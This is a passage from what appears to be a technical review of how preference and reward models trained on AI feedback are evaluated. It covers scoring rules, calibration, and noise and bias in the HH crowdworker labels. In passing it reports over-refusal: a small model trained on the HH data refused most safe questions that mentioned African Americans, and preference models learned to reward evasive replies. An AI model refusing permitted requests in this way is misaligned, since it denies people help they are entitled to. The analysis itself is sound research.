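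The curriculum method scored highest in all four columns. Lin and colleagues give no test size or error bars for these accuracies. Assuming independent samples, the 6-point gain over conventional RLAIF on harmlessness with LLaMA-3-8B would be significant with a little over 400 test pairs, and the 3-point gain on helpfulness with Gemma would need nearly 1,800. None of the other three methods used the same mixture of pairs, so the accuracies also don't show how much of the benefit comes from the mixture and how much from the order of the pairs.

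The labels in the second and third stages assume that a deliberately good response beats an ordinary one and that an ordinary one beats a deliberately bad one. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted this assumption in 11% to 15% of the Gemma pairs on the two HH tasks, and in 4% to 9% of the LLaMA-3-8B pairs. These figures measure agreement with another AI, not with people, but they suggest that automatic labels become less noisy as the generating model gets better at following instructions.

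Lin and colleagues' 81% accuracy on helpfulness is higher than the 76.0% that Lee and colleagues got from human labels, but this doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones. The two studies started from different models (LLaMA-3-8B for Lin, PaLM 2 XS for Lee) and may have used different test pairs, and Lin and colleagues did not train a preference model on human labels for comparison. They also don't report assigned probabilities.

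The preference models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reach similar scores on human labels from outside the HH dataset. The three listed models matched the human labels on 71.0% to 81.2% of an internal test set, and the largest scored highest. People and AI systems curated the training data together, so the result can't be credited to AI feedback alone.

Two studies that relabelled HH data reached different results. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) found that preference models trained on AI labels mostly beat those trained on the original human labels on the safety part of RewardBench. However, *Skywork-Reward-V2* cautions that most such benchmarks have synthetic or automatically generated labels, so a higher score need not mean closer agreement with people. In *RLTHF* (2025), by contrast, training with human labels produced a better assistant than training with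 GPT-4o's labels.

### Newer models as judges

The feedback models in these HH tests date from 2024 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from studies that use language models as judges on other tasks, and it covers only the labels, not preference models trained on them.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) comes closest to a preference test. It compared AI judges with the majority preference of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, a difference well within sampling error. Their kappas, 0.44 and 0.27, are much further apart. These values imply expected chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini, so more of Gemini's agreement could have come from favouring the side that the experts usually favoured.

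Combining three AI judges by majority vote didn't improve agreement with the experts, which was 69.2%. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, and AI judges may make many of the same ones. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of ethical judgments, frontier models agreed with one another 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for people.

On some narrower tasks, AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other:

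| Task | Label agreement, AI judge and person | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a response breaks a given rule | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Rating the severity of safety failures in a model's reasoning, from 1 to 5 | 84.7% | 80.9% |

The first row comes from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), with 90 items, and the second from *Chain of Risk* (2026), with a validation sample of 80. Both samples are too small for gaps of 2 to 4 points to mean much. Checking a response against a stated rule is more clearly defined than choosing the more helpful of two answers, so these percentages don't predict how well the same judges would do on HH pairs.

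Both studies compare the judge with individual people. Many other studies use a pooled label, such as a majority vote, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass humans when the human raters disagree. For example, if three people and an AI judge each pick the better of two responses 80% of the time, with independent errors, any two of the people agree 68% of the time. The majority vote of all three people is right about 90% of the time, and the judge agrees with it 74% of the time, so the judge looks 6 points better than the people even though it is equally accurate.

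The HH labels are individual crowdworkers' choices, so they have the opposite problem. If those crowdworkers were right 80% of the time, a preference model that always picked the better response would score only 80%.

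## What does the assigned probability add to accuracy, and how can it mislead?

Assigned probability distinguishes a 51% prediction from a 99% one, which binary accuracy counts equally. On helpfulness, for example, Yang and colleagues' two 30B preference models have almost the same accuracy, but RLCD-30B gives the preferred response an average probability of 0.628, compared with 0.551 for RLAIF-30B. The size of a preference matters in training because a reward model with larger score gaps has a stronger effect on the policy.

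The higher average may reflect closer agreement with people, but a model can also raise its assigned probability just by being more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

### Why overconfidence pays

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the gold label comes from one of them picked at random. If a model gives A the probability q, its expected assigned probability is

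0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1. The true answer, 0.6, earns 0.52, while a false claim of certainty earns 0.60.

Two other scores work differently. With P as the probability given to the gold response, the log loss is −log P and the Brier score is (1 − P)². Lower is better for both. Here are the expected values for the same pair:

| Probability given to A | Assigned probability | Log loss | Brier score |
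|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| **0.6 (true)** | 0.52 | **0.67** | **0.24** |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | **0.60** | infinite | 0.40 |

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against "intuitively appealing but improper" alternatives, and assigned probability is one of these. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that the best strategy under it is to round every probability to 0 or 1, which makes the score equal to accuracy. Accuracy is proper, but not strictly. It scores 0.6 and 0.99 the same, so it neither penalizes nor rewards overconfidence.

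A developer could exploit this without improving the model. Multiplying every score by a large constant moves the assigned probability towards the accuracy, while leaving the rankings and the accuracy unchanged. This would raise RLAIF-30B's assigned probability from 0.551 to nearly 0.662, well above RLCD-30B's. Developers already train preference models with log loss, which is a strictly proper score, so they could report it on the test pairs instead with no extra work.

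*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same mistake. It suggests protecting calibration during reinforcement learning with a penalty equal to the distance between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 if it reported 60% confidence but only 0.40 if it reported 100%, so the penalty would encourage overconfidence.

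### What a calibrated model can score

Accuracy and assigned probability together can sometimes show that a model is miscalibrated. Let c be the model's confidence in a pair, which is the probability it gives to the response it ranks higher, so c lies between 0.5 and 1. A calibrated model is right on a share c of the pairs where its confidence is c, so its accuracy, a, equals its average confidence.

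On these pairs, the gold response gets the probability c when the model is right and 1 − c when it is wrong. The average is

c × c + (1 − c)(1 − c) = 1 − 2c(1 − c)

This curve bends upwards. For a given average confidence, the result is therefore lowest when every pair has the same confidence, c = a. It is highest when the confidences are as spread out as possible, with some pairs at 0.5 and the rest at 1. To average a, a share 2a − 1 of the pairs must be at 1, and the assigned probability is then (2a − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2a) = a. For a calibrated model, then,

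1 − 2a(1 − a) ≤ assigned probability ≤ a

RLAIF-7B's accuracy on helpfulness was 60.6%. A calibrated model with that accuracy would assign the human-preferred response an average probability between 0.522 and 0.606. RLAIF-7B assigned it 0.508, so the model was underconfident. Assuming it was at least as accurate on the pairs where it was more confident, its average confidence was at most about 54%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the low probability, even if the test had only 1,000 pairs.

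For RLCD-30B, with an accuracy of 66.7%, the range is 0.556 to 0.667. The reported 0.628 is inside it, but this doesn't show that the model was calibrated. Two very different models would produce the same pair of averages:

- One has 88% confidence in 44% of the pairs and is right on 88% of them. On the rest it has almost no preference and is right half the time. It is perfectly calibrated.
- The other has 88% confidence in every pair and is right on 66.7% of them. It is badly overconfident.

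The Brier score would clearly distinguish the calibrated model, at 0.19, from the overconfident one, at 0.27. A model that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so the overconfident model does worse by this measure than constant guessing.

On helpfulness, RLAIF-30B's assigned probability of 0.551 is almost exactly the lowest that a calibrated model with its accuracy could have. A calibrated model would score that low only if it had about 66% confidence in nearly every pair, so RLAIF-30B may well have been slightly underconfident. It could still be closer to calibrated than RLCD-30B, even though its assigned probability is 0.077 lower.

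The average assigned probability can also hide a gain in accuracy, as it did on harmlessness. Going from the 7B to the 30B feedback model raised accuracy by 10 points, but the average barely changed, from 0.492 to 0.489. The likely explanation is that RLAIF-30B was more confident, so each of its mistakes lowered the average more. If each model's confidence didn't vary between pairs, these figures would imply confidence of about 53% for RLAIF-7B and 63% for RLAIF-30B. Neither model was calibrated on harmlessness, since both were less than 50% accurate and a calibrated model's true accuracy can't be below 50%.

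### Drawing a reliability curve

To find out whether a model is calibrated, researchers need to look at its predictions by level of confidence. A reliability curve does this in four steps:

1. For each test pair, record the model's confidence and whether the human label agrees with its choice.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by confidence, such as 50–60%, 60–70% and so on.
3. In each bin, work out the average confidence and the share of pairs on which people agreed with the model.
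4. Plot the second figure against the first, and add a diagonal line for perfect calibration.

Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. If the average confidence in a bin is 85% and people agree with the model on 70% of the pairs, the point is 15 percentage points below the diagonal. One human label per pair is enough because each bin's agreement rate is calculated from many pairs. The bins need to be reasonably full, though, since even with 100 pairs in a bin, the standard error of the agreement rate can be as large as 5 percentage points.

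Some researchers plot the probability of the first response instead, which runs from 0 to 1. This requires shuffling the pairs, because if the gold response always comes first, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin and the curve doesn't measure calibration. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stores the preferred item second in every pair, so its diagrams cover only half the probability range.

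Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. With n_b of the N pairs in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |agreement in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every response nearly the same score, and so ranked them at random, would have an ECE close to zero. Gneiting and Raftery say forecasts should be as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on few outcomes, while staying calibrated. The Brier score and log loss reward both sharpness and calibration.

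### How well calibrated are preference models?

In the paper that introduced the HH dataset, Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the difference between the two scores and compared the result with the logistic curve. They held out 35% of the data for this, instead of their usual 5%, to get better statistics. Preference models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident.

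Bai and colleagues cared about calibration because they planned to use the scores as rewards. If a score difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, a developer can predict how often people will prefer a policy whose average score has risen by 1. The prediction holds only for responses like those in the calibration test, and the researchers found serious failures when training pushed policies to much higher scores.

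A preference model can also be confidently wrong about unusual test pairs. On a separate set of comparisons written by Anthropic researchers, the largest preference model was confidently wrong about three pairs. In each, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one gave a thorough but misleading answer. In a pair about how US presidential elections work, the model strongly preferred a detailed explanation with subtle errors to "I don't know". Bai and colleagues point out that the model's training data contained only text written by models, so a misleading answer written by a person was unfamiliar.

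All of these preference models were trained on human labels and, except in that last test, were tested on labels from the same crowdworkers. Calibration is easiest in this setting. A model trained on AI feedback, by contrast, has to predict the choices of people whose labels were not in its training data.

More recently, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of reward models in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They measured ECE on RewardBench 2 by converting each model's scores for four responses into probabilities that each was the best. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but ranking the models by calibration didn't give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is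 a poorer guide in mathematics because a small slip can make an otherwise good answer completely wrong.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also found that accuracy and calibration improved together. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 69.6% for its baseline to 90.9% for its best model, while ECE fell from 26.7% to 5.2%. Here ECE measures how well the model sorts single responses into bad, normal and good, so these ECE figures aren't comparable with those for pairs.

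Calibration is fairly easy to repair when some human labels are available. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the score differences on half of a benchmark and got an ECE below 3% on the other half. The paper argues that its training method favours good calibration, but the fitting step must explain part of this result, since it uses labels from the same benchmark. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead sorted the predictions of open preference models into bins and replaced each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin, again using half of the data. This brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies.

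### Hard, soft and clamped labels

Yang and colleagues think RLCD's preference models produced larger gaps between scores because they were trained on hard labels. Many of LLaMA-7B's soft labels were close to 50/50, so training on them favoured only small gaps.

Hard labels lead to strong preferences only if they are consistent. Suppose 100 training pairs look alike to the preference model, and hard labels favour one kind of response in 60 of them and the other kind in 40. The loss is lowest when the model gives the first kind a probability of 0.6, the same as if all 100 pairs had a soft label of 0.6, because only the average label matters for pairs the model can't tell apart. RLCD's labels should be unusually consistent, because one response in each pair comes from a prompt asking for a bad one. The stronger preferences may therefore result as much from how the pairs are made as from the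 use of hard labels.

Training on RLAIF's pairs with hard labels would help to separate these explanations. Yang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-7B, but they reported results only for the finished assistants. GPT-4 preferred RLCD-7B's responses to those of the hard-label version in 85.3% of harmlessness comparisons, and to those of the original soft-label version in 84.8%. Hard labels evidently did little to close the gap with RLCD, but without the preference model's assigned probability, it is impossible to tell whether they made its preferences stronger. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the test with LLaMA-30B because its soft labels were already much further from 50/50.

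In the *Constitutional AI* experiments, Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones when the feedback model answered without step-by-step reasoning. They suspect this was because the soft labels were already fairly well calibrated. On their test comparisons, the probabilities from a 52-billion-parameter feedback model were reasonably close to the observed frequencies. Rounding the probabilities to hard labels loses this calibration. Among pairs where a calibrated feedback model gives 0.6, the favoured response is better only 60% of the time, but rounding gives all of them a label of 1. The errors can't average out because no label in the group favours the other response.

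Step-by-step reasoning causes the same problem, because it pushes the labels close to 0 or 1. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more than clamping them to between 0.2 and 0.8. Bai and colleagues based these comparisons on how good the responses seemed and published no figures.

Labels clamped this tightly are likely to produce an underconfident preference model. If the model gave 60% to its choice in every pair and was right on 70% of them, its assigned probability would be 0.54, below the minimum of 0.58 for a calibrated model with the same accuracy. A developer choosing between labelling methods by assigned probability would probably have rejected the one that Bai and colleagues settled on. Some of the benefit of clamping may have had little to do with calibration, because clamping also shrinks the differences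 in reward and so gives more weight to the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Hard labels sometimes work better than soft ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained models to score individual steps in a solution, using labels based on eight attempts to finish the problem from each step. Hard and soft labels did about equally well on the raw data, but hard labels did substantially better after the researchers filtered out unreliable ones. They explain that a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.75 for a correct step is wrong. But whether one response is more helpful than another often has no definite answer, and a label of 0.75 can then describe a real division of opinion.

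### Can feedback models supply good probabilities?

Soft labels help only if the feedback model's probabilities reflect how likely it is to be right, and recent studies of AI judges are discouraging. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' stated confidence was well above their accuracy. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models chose the more relevant of two texts, and a Gemma model's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. In about 75% of the cases where a model reversed its choice after the two texts swapped places, its confidence was above 0.95 both times.

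The method used to obtain the probability makes a large difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared three methods on 490 pairs and gave calibration figures for two. One asked the judge to state the probability that response A was better. The other calculated it from the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token, which is essentially how *Constitutional AI* produces soft labels. For each bin, the table gives the average probability and how often A was better according to the reference labels.

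| Bin | Stated by the judge | A was better | From token probabilities | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

When the token probabilities gave A a 98% chance of being better, A was better only 61% of the time. Most of the token-probability predictions were in the top and bottom bins, so the three middle rows for this method are based on few pairs. The average error across the bins was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated probabilities. Bai and colleagues took their soft labels from a pretrained model without assistant training, so their good experience with token probabilities may not apply to the judges developers use now.

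Asking the judge about each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities helps. If a judge gives A 95% when it comes first and 5% when it comes second, the average is 50%, which correctly reflects the lack of a stable preference. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) found that uncertainty estimates based on this average were better calibrated than standard ones. They then let the judge abstain on uncertain pairs and kept its error rate on the rest just under their 10% target.

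Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared rescaling a judge's probabilities with training it on a reward based on the Brier score. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Agreement with the majority | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Trained with the Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |

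Rescaling improved calibration without changing any rankings, so agreement with human labels stayed the same. Training gave a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE) than rescaling but a much better Brier score, because the trained judge was also right more often.

The "majority" in this experiment came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people. Li and colleagues had the model label each test pair ten times while playing different personas, and treated the split in its answers as the true division of opinion. A judge can be well calibrated to such labels and still misjudge how divided people are. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, found a similar gap in a much simpler task, recognising handwritten digits. Models were uncertain about the same images as people when trained on soft labels from people,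 but not when trained on synthetic ones.

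## How reliable are the human labels that serve as the gold standard?

Binary accuracy and assigned probability both count the crowdworker's choice as the right answer. But when Anthropic's researchers labelled some of the pairs in the HH dataset themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A preference model may therefore be unable to score high against these labels, or may do so partly by copying the crowdworkers' habits.

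### How crowdworkers labelled the HH pairs

Bai and colleagues got about 80% of their data from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork, a freelancing site. In the helpfulness task, workers chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response. The other response counts as the preferred one.

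Bai and colleagues gave workers some guidance on helpfulness, such as never to reward a false statement, but mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. After dropping the weakest preferences, the researchers weighted the rest equally, so a slight preference counts as much in a test as an obvious one.

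The researchers did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. At one stage about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers chose whom to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations were. They also tried having workers review each other's choices. But workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the two responses were harder to tell apart, so low agreement was a poor sign of careless labelling.

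### How often people agree

The 63% figure comes from about 320 test pairs, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, an assistant from the same year, agreed more often. Those who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. It used a screening test only for the first group, so screening doesn't seem to explain the higher agreement.

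The comparison with 63% is only rough, though, because OpenAI measured agreement between labellers doing the same job, while Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers, who were reading other people's conversations and may have had different standards.

### What random mistakes do to a score

Suppose that one response in every pair really is better, and that random mistakes flip a share e of the labels. A model that picks the better response with probability a can match the label in two ways: both are right, or both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

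a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

| True accuracy a | Measured accuracy, e = 0.10 | Measured accuracy, e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 60% |
| 80% | 74% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 75% |

If a fraction e of the human labels are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 1 − e. Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. At e = 0.25, a 10-point lead in true accuracy shows up as 5 points, and a researcher needs about four times as many test pairs to detect it.

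If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate, their agreement reveals that rate. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.63

This rearranges to (1 − 2e)² = 0.26, which gives e ≈ 0.245 and a ceiling of about 75%. Sampling error in the 63% means the ceiling could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The same calculation gives ceilings of 84% and 87% for the two InstructGPT groups.

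The equal error rates are an assumption, and the ceiling depends heavily on it. With different rates for researchers and crowdworkers, the condition becomes (1 − 2e_r)(1 − 2e_c) = 0.26, and many combinations satisfy it:

| Researchers' error rate | Crowdworkers' error rate | Ceiling on crowdworkers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 66% |
| 24.5% | 24.5% | 75% |
| 35% | 7% | 93% |

The crowdworker wrote the prompt and knew what they wanted from it, so the last row is somewhat plausible for helpfulness, even though it may seem natural to trust the researchers more.

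The calculation also assumes that raters are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair. If instead everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and picked at random on the rest, two people would still agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%), but the best possible model would also score only 63%. So if raters are equally reliable and agree 63% of the time, the best possible model can score at most 75%.

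Yet published scores on HH labels are higher. Lee and colleagues' preference model trained on human labels reached 76.0% on helpfulness, and Lin and colleagues reached 81% with AI feedback. With purely random label errors, a score of 81% would be possible only if at most 19% of the labels were wrong. The 320 pairs may well have been unusually hard, as Bai and colleagues suspected, or the researchers may have made more of the mistakes. Many of the crowd's departures from the researchers' standard may also have been systematic.

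### Tastes that a whole crowd shares

Random mistakes in the labels limit a model's agreement with them because no model can predict them, but a model can learn tastes that labelers share. Suppose crowdworkers pick the better response in 75 of 100 pairs, and in the other 25 they pick the worse one because it is longer. A model that always picks the better response scores 75%, while one that has learned exactly when crowdworkers favor length scores 100%, despite choosing the worse response in a quarter of the pairs.

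Labellers also agree more when they share tastes or make the same mistakes. If two people are both fooled by a made-up web link, their agreement will raise the accuracy estimated by the formula above.

The three-way comparison by Bai and colleagues is consistent with labels that reflect both random mistakes and shared tastes. Their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, presumably because training on many labels averaged out some individual mistakes. But the model agreed with the crowdworkers even more often. If random mistakes were the only source of disagreement and both groups made them equally often, the model would have agreed with both groups equally.

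OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments give a rough estimate of how much a reward model's accuracy depends on which labellers it was trained on. OpenAI split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers in the remaining group with 69.6%, a gap of about 3 points. Tastes shared by all five groups would not show up in this gap.

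Some of these tastes are simple. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the features that people favoured in a dataset without guessing them in advance. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 plain-language concepts, such as an answer in several paragraphs with headers, explained much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Tastes also differ between groups of people. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found almost no preference for less harmful responses in votes from general chatbot arenas, unlike in the labels of the two other datasets it examined.

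A preference model trained only on AI feedback is not trained on the HH crowdworkers' labels, so it may agree with them less often because it hasn't learned their habits, even where its ratings are sound. Shared biases can also inflate agreement, for example if both the feedback model and the crowdworkers favour longer responses or a confident tone.

### Reward models as judges of the labels

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the HH labels by counting how many of eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench gave the human-preferred response the higher score.

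| Reward models agreeing with the human label | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% | 37.1% |

On just over 25% of the pairs, and on 39% of the harmlessness pairs, fewer than half of the eight models agreed with the human label. In one pair where all eight disagreed with the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labeled as better suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, and the other suggests a bed and toys.

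An obvious objection to this method is that it uses reward models to check human labels. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may differ from true human preferences. Using eight models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may share many. The problem is worse when the aim is to test AI feedback, because Yeh and colleagues name UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, as typical training data for such reward models. Discarding the human labels that disagree with these models would make the test easier for any model trained on similar AI labels.

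As a check, the researchers had three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. These annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". They agreed with the original label more often when more reward models had agreed with it, so the reward models' agreement with a label was clearly a sign of its reliability.

Where all eight models disputed a label and the annotators also overruled it, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to clear mistakes. Even if that share applied to every pair in the top row, such mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset, far below the 24.5% error rate calculated above. The other rows presumably contain mistakes too, but few of the remaining disputes the researchers examined looked like simple slips. In many harmlessness pairs, both responses gave harmful advice or missed the point, and the annotators saw no good reason to prefer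 either.

Yeh and colleagues also made a cleaned version of the dataset by flipping the labels that all eight models disagreed with and removing pairs in which both responses were likely to be bad. A model trained on the original data correctly predicted 72% of the preferences in the original test set, and one trained on the cleaned data predicted 83% in the cleaned test set. The committee chose which labels to flip and which pairs to remove, so the 11-point rise is weak evidence of better agreement with people.

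### What the harmlessness labels prefer

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset by reading it. They took a random 10% of the harmlessness conversations, about 4,200, and sorted the versions that crowdworkers had preferred into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable. The assistant refused for reasons of safety or explained why the request was harmful.
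- 44.5% were unhelpful. The assistant produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it.
- 43.7% were harmful. The assistant answered the harmful request or voiced a harmful opinion, and the alternative was worse.

The gold response in a harmlessness test is usually the less bad of two poor ones, so a preference model could do well on such pairs without having to recognise a good refusal. These figures don't mean that 88% of the labels are wrong, because a crowdworker who chose a garbled reply over bomb-making instructions still ranked the pair correctly.

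The shortage of good refusals is partly due to how workers collected the data. Bai and colleagues say that because each conversation continued from the more harmful response, a model can learn from the labels what to avoid but little about how to reply skilfully to a harmful request. They planned to have red-teamers pick the best response in future, although some workers in early trials found it confusing to provoke harmful responses while rewarding harmless ones.

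The audit also found that red-teamers had very different ideas of harm. Some prompts were about violent crime, while one asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record severity, so an accuracy score counts both kinds of prompt equally. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in harmlessness prompts than in helpfulness prompts. After training on the full dataset, a small model, GPT-2 large, refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those with the word "older".

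Only one person, a study author, sorted each conversation. The line between "unhelpful" and "acceptable" must sometimes have been a matter of opinion, so the percentages are less exact than they look.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

Workers can give different labels because one clicked the wrong button or because one prefers shorter answers, and the labels alone don't show which. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls variation noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. If 60% of people prefer response A, the best possible model matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. The maximum would be the same if everyone preferred A but mistakes flipped 40% of the labels. Better instructions and more care would raise that maximum only if the disagreement came from mistakes.

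The HH dataset has only one label per pair, so it can't show which pairs people disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair. People clearly disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In a hand-checked sample, the level of detail played a part in about 40% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses, which some labellers may have missed, played a part in 14% to 24%. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as style or an ambiguous request.

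Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on preference data that included disagreements scored one response above the other by about as much when people disagreed as when they agreed.

Two results on data cleaning also suggest that the HH labels contain both mistakes and disagreement. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used a committee of six reward models to find suspect labels, then compared flipping those labels with removing the pairs. They scored the resulting assistants with a separate reward model. For labels that all six models disagreed with, flipping gave a higher average score than removal (6.84 against 6.28). For labels that any majority disagreed with, removal scored higher (7.29 against 7.01). This pattern would be expected if unanimous votes against a label mostly expose mistakes and split votes often mark pairs without a clear winner. But the evidence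 is weak, because the second gap is small and the scores came from another reward model.

Safety labels can depend on who the labellers are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work on a dataset called DICES, in which demographic factors predicted disagreements about safety. Of the 28 regular HH workers who answered Anthropic's survey, 23 were between 25 and 44. In its own study of mental health experts, *Expert Evaluation* traced their disagreements to different professional frameworks and norms, so hiring experts doesn't necessarily produce a single right answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that how developers pool conflicting labels determines which interpretations a model can learn.

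People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such cases. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, PluriHarms, someone rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

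Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers reflect no settled preference. A person may have no opinion about a greeting and type a number anyway, or may form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Repeated questions can reveal both problems, but not that one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive, because each may apply their own meaning consistently. The HH instructions were open enough to allow many such differences in interpretation.

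In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and excluding the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters also scored items one at a time, so these results don't give an error rate for choices between two responses.

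### When the meaning of "harmless" changed

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers a new instruction for comparing finished assistants. If two responses were similarly harmless, workers should choose the more thoughtful and open one over the more evasive one. In the earlier example of hacking into a neighbour's wifi, "I can't answer that" and a refusal that explains why hacking invades the neighbour's privacy are both harmless, but workers following the new instruction would choose the refusal with the explanation.

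The original HH workers had judged only harm. Bai and colleagues think this probably produced many labels favouring evasive replies, and that preference models trained on them learned to reward evasiveness. The new instruction applied only to the comparisons between assistants, so the preference models that used human labels for harmlessness still learned from the original labels.

In the earlier paper, workers rated an assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness as far more harmless than one trained for helpfulness alone. Under the new instruction, the gap was much smaller. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for evasiveness, although they had also switched to workers from a different company, Surge AI.

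The HH test labels still follow the 2022 standard. If a preference model trained on AI feedback favours explained refusals, it could therefore do well under the new instruction but lose points on HH pairs for the same choice.

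## Why can agreement on harmlessness prompts fall below chance?

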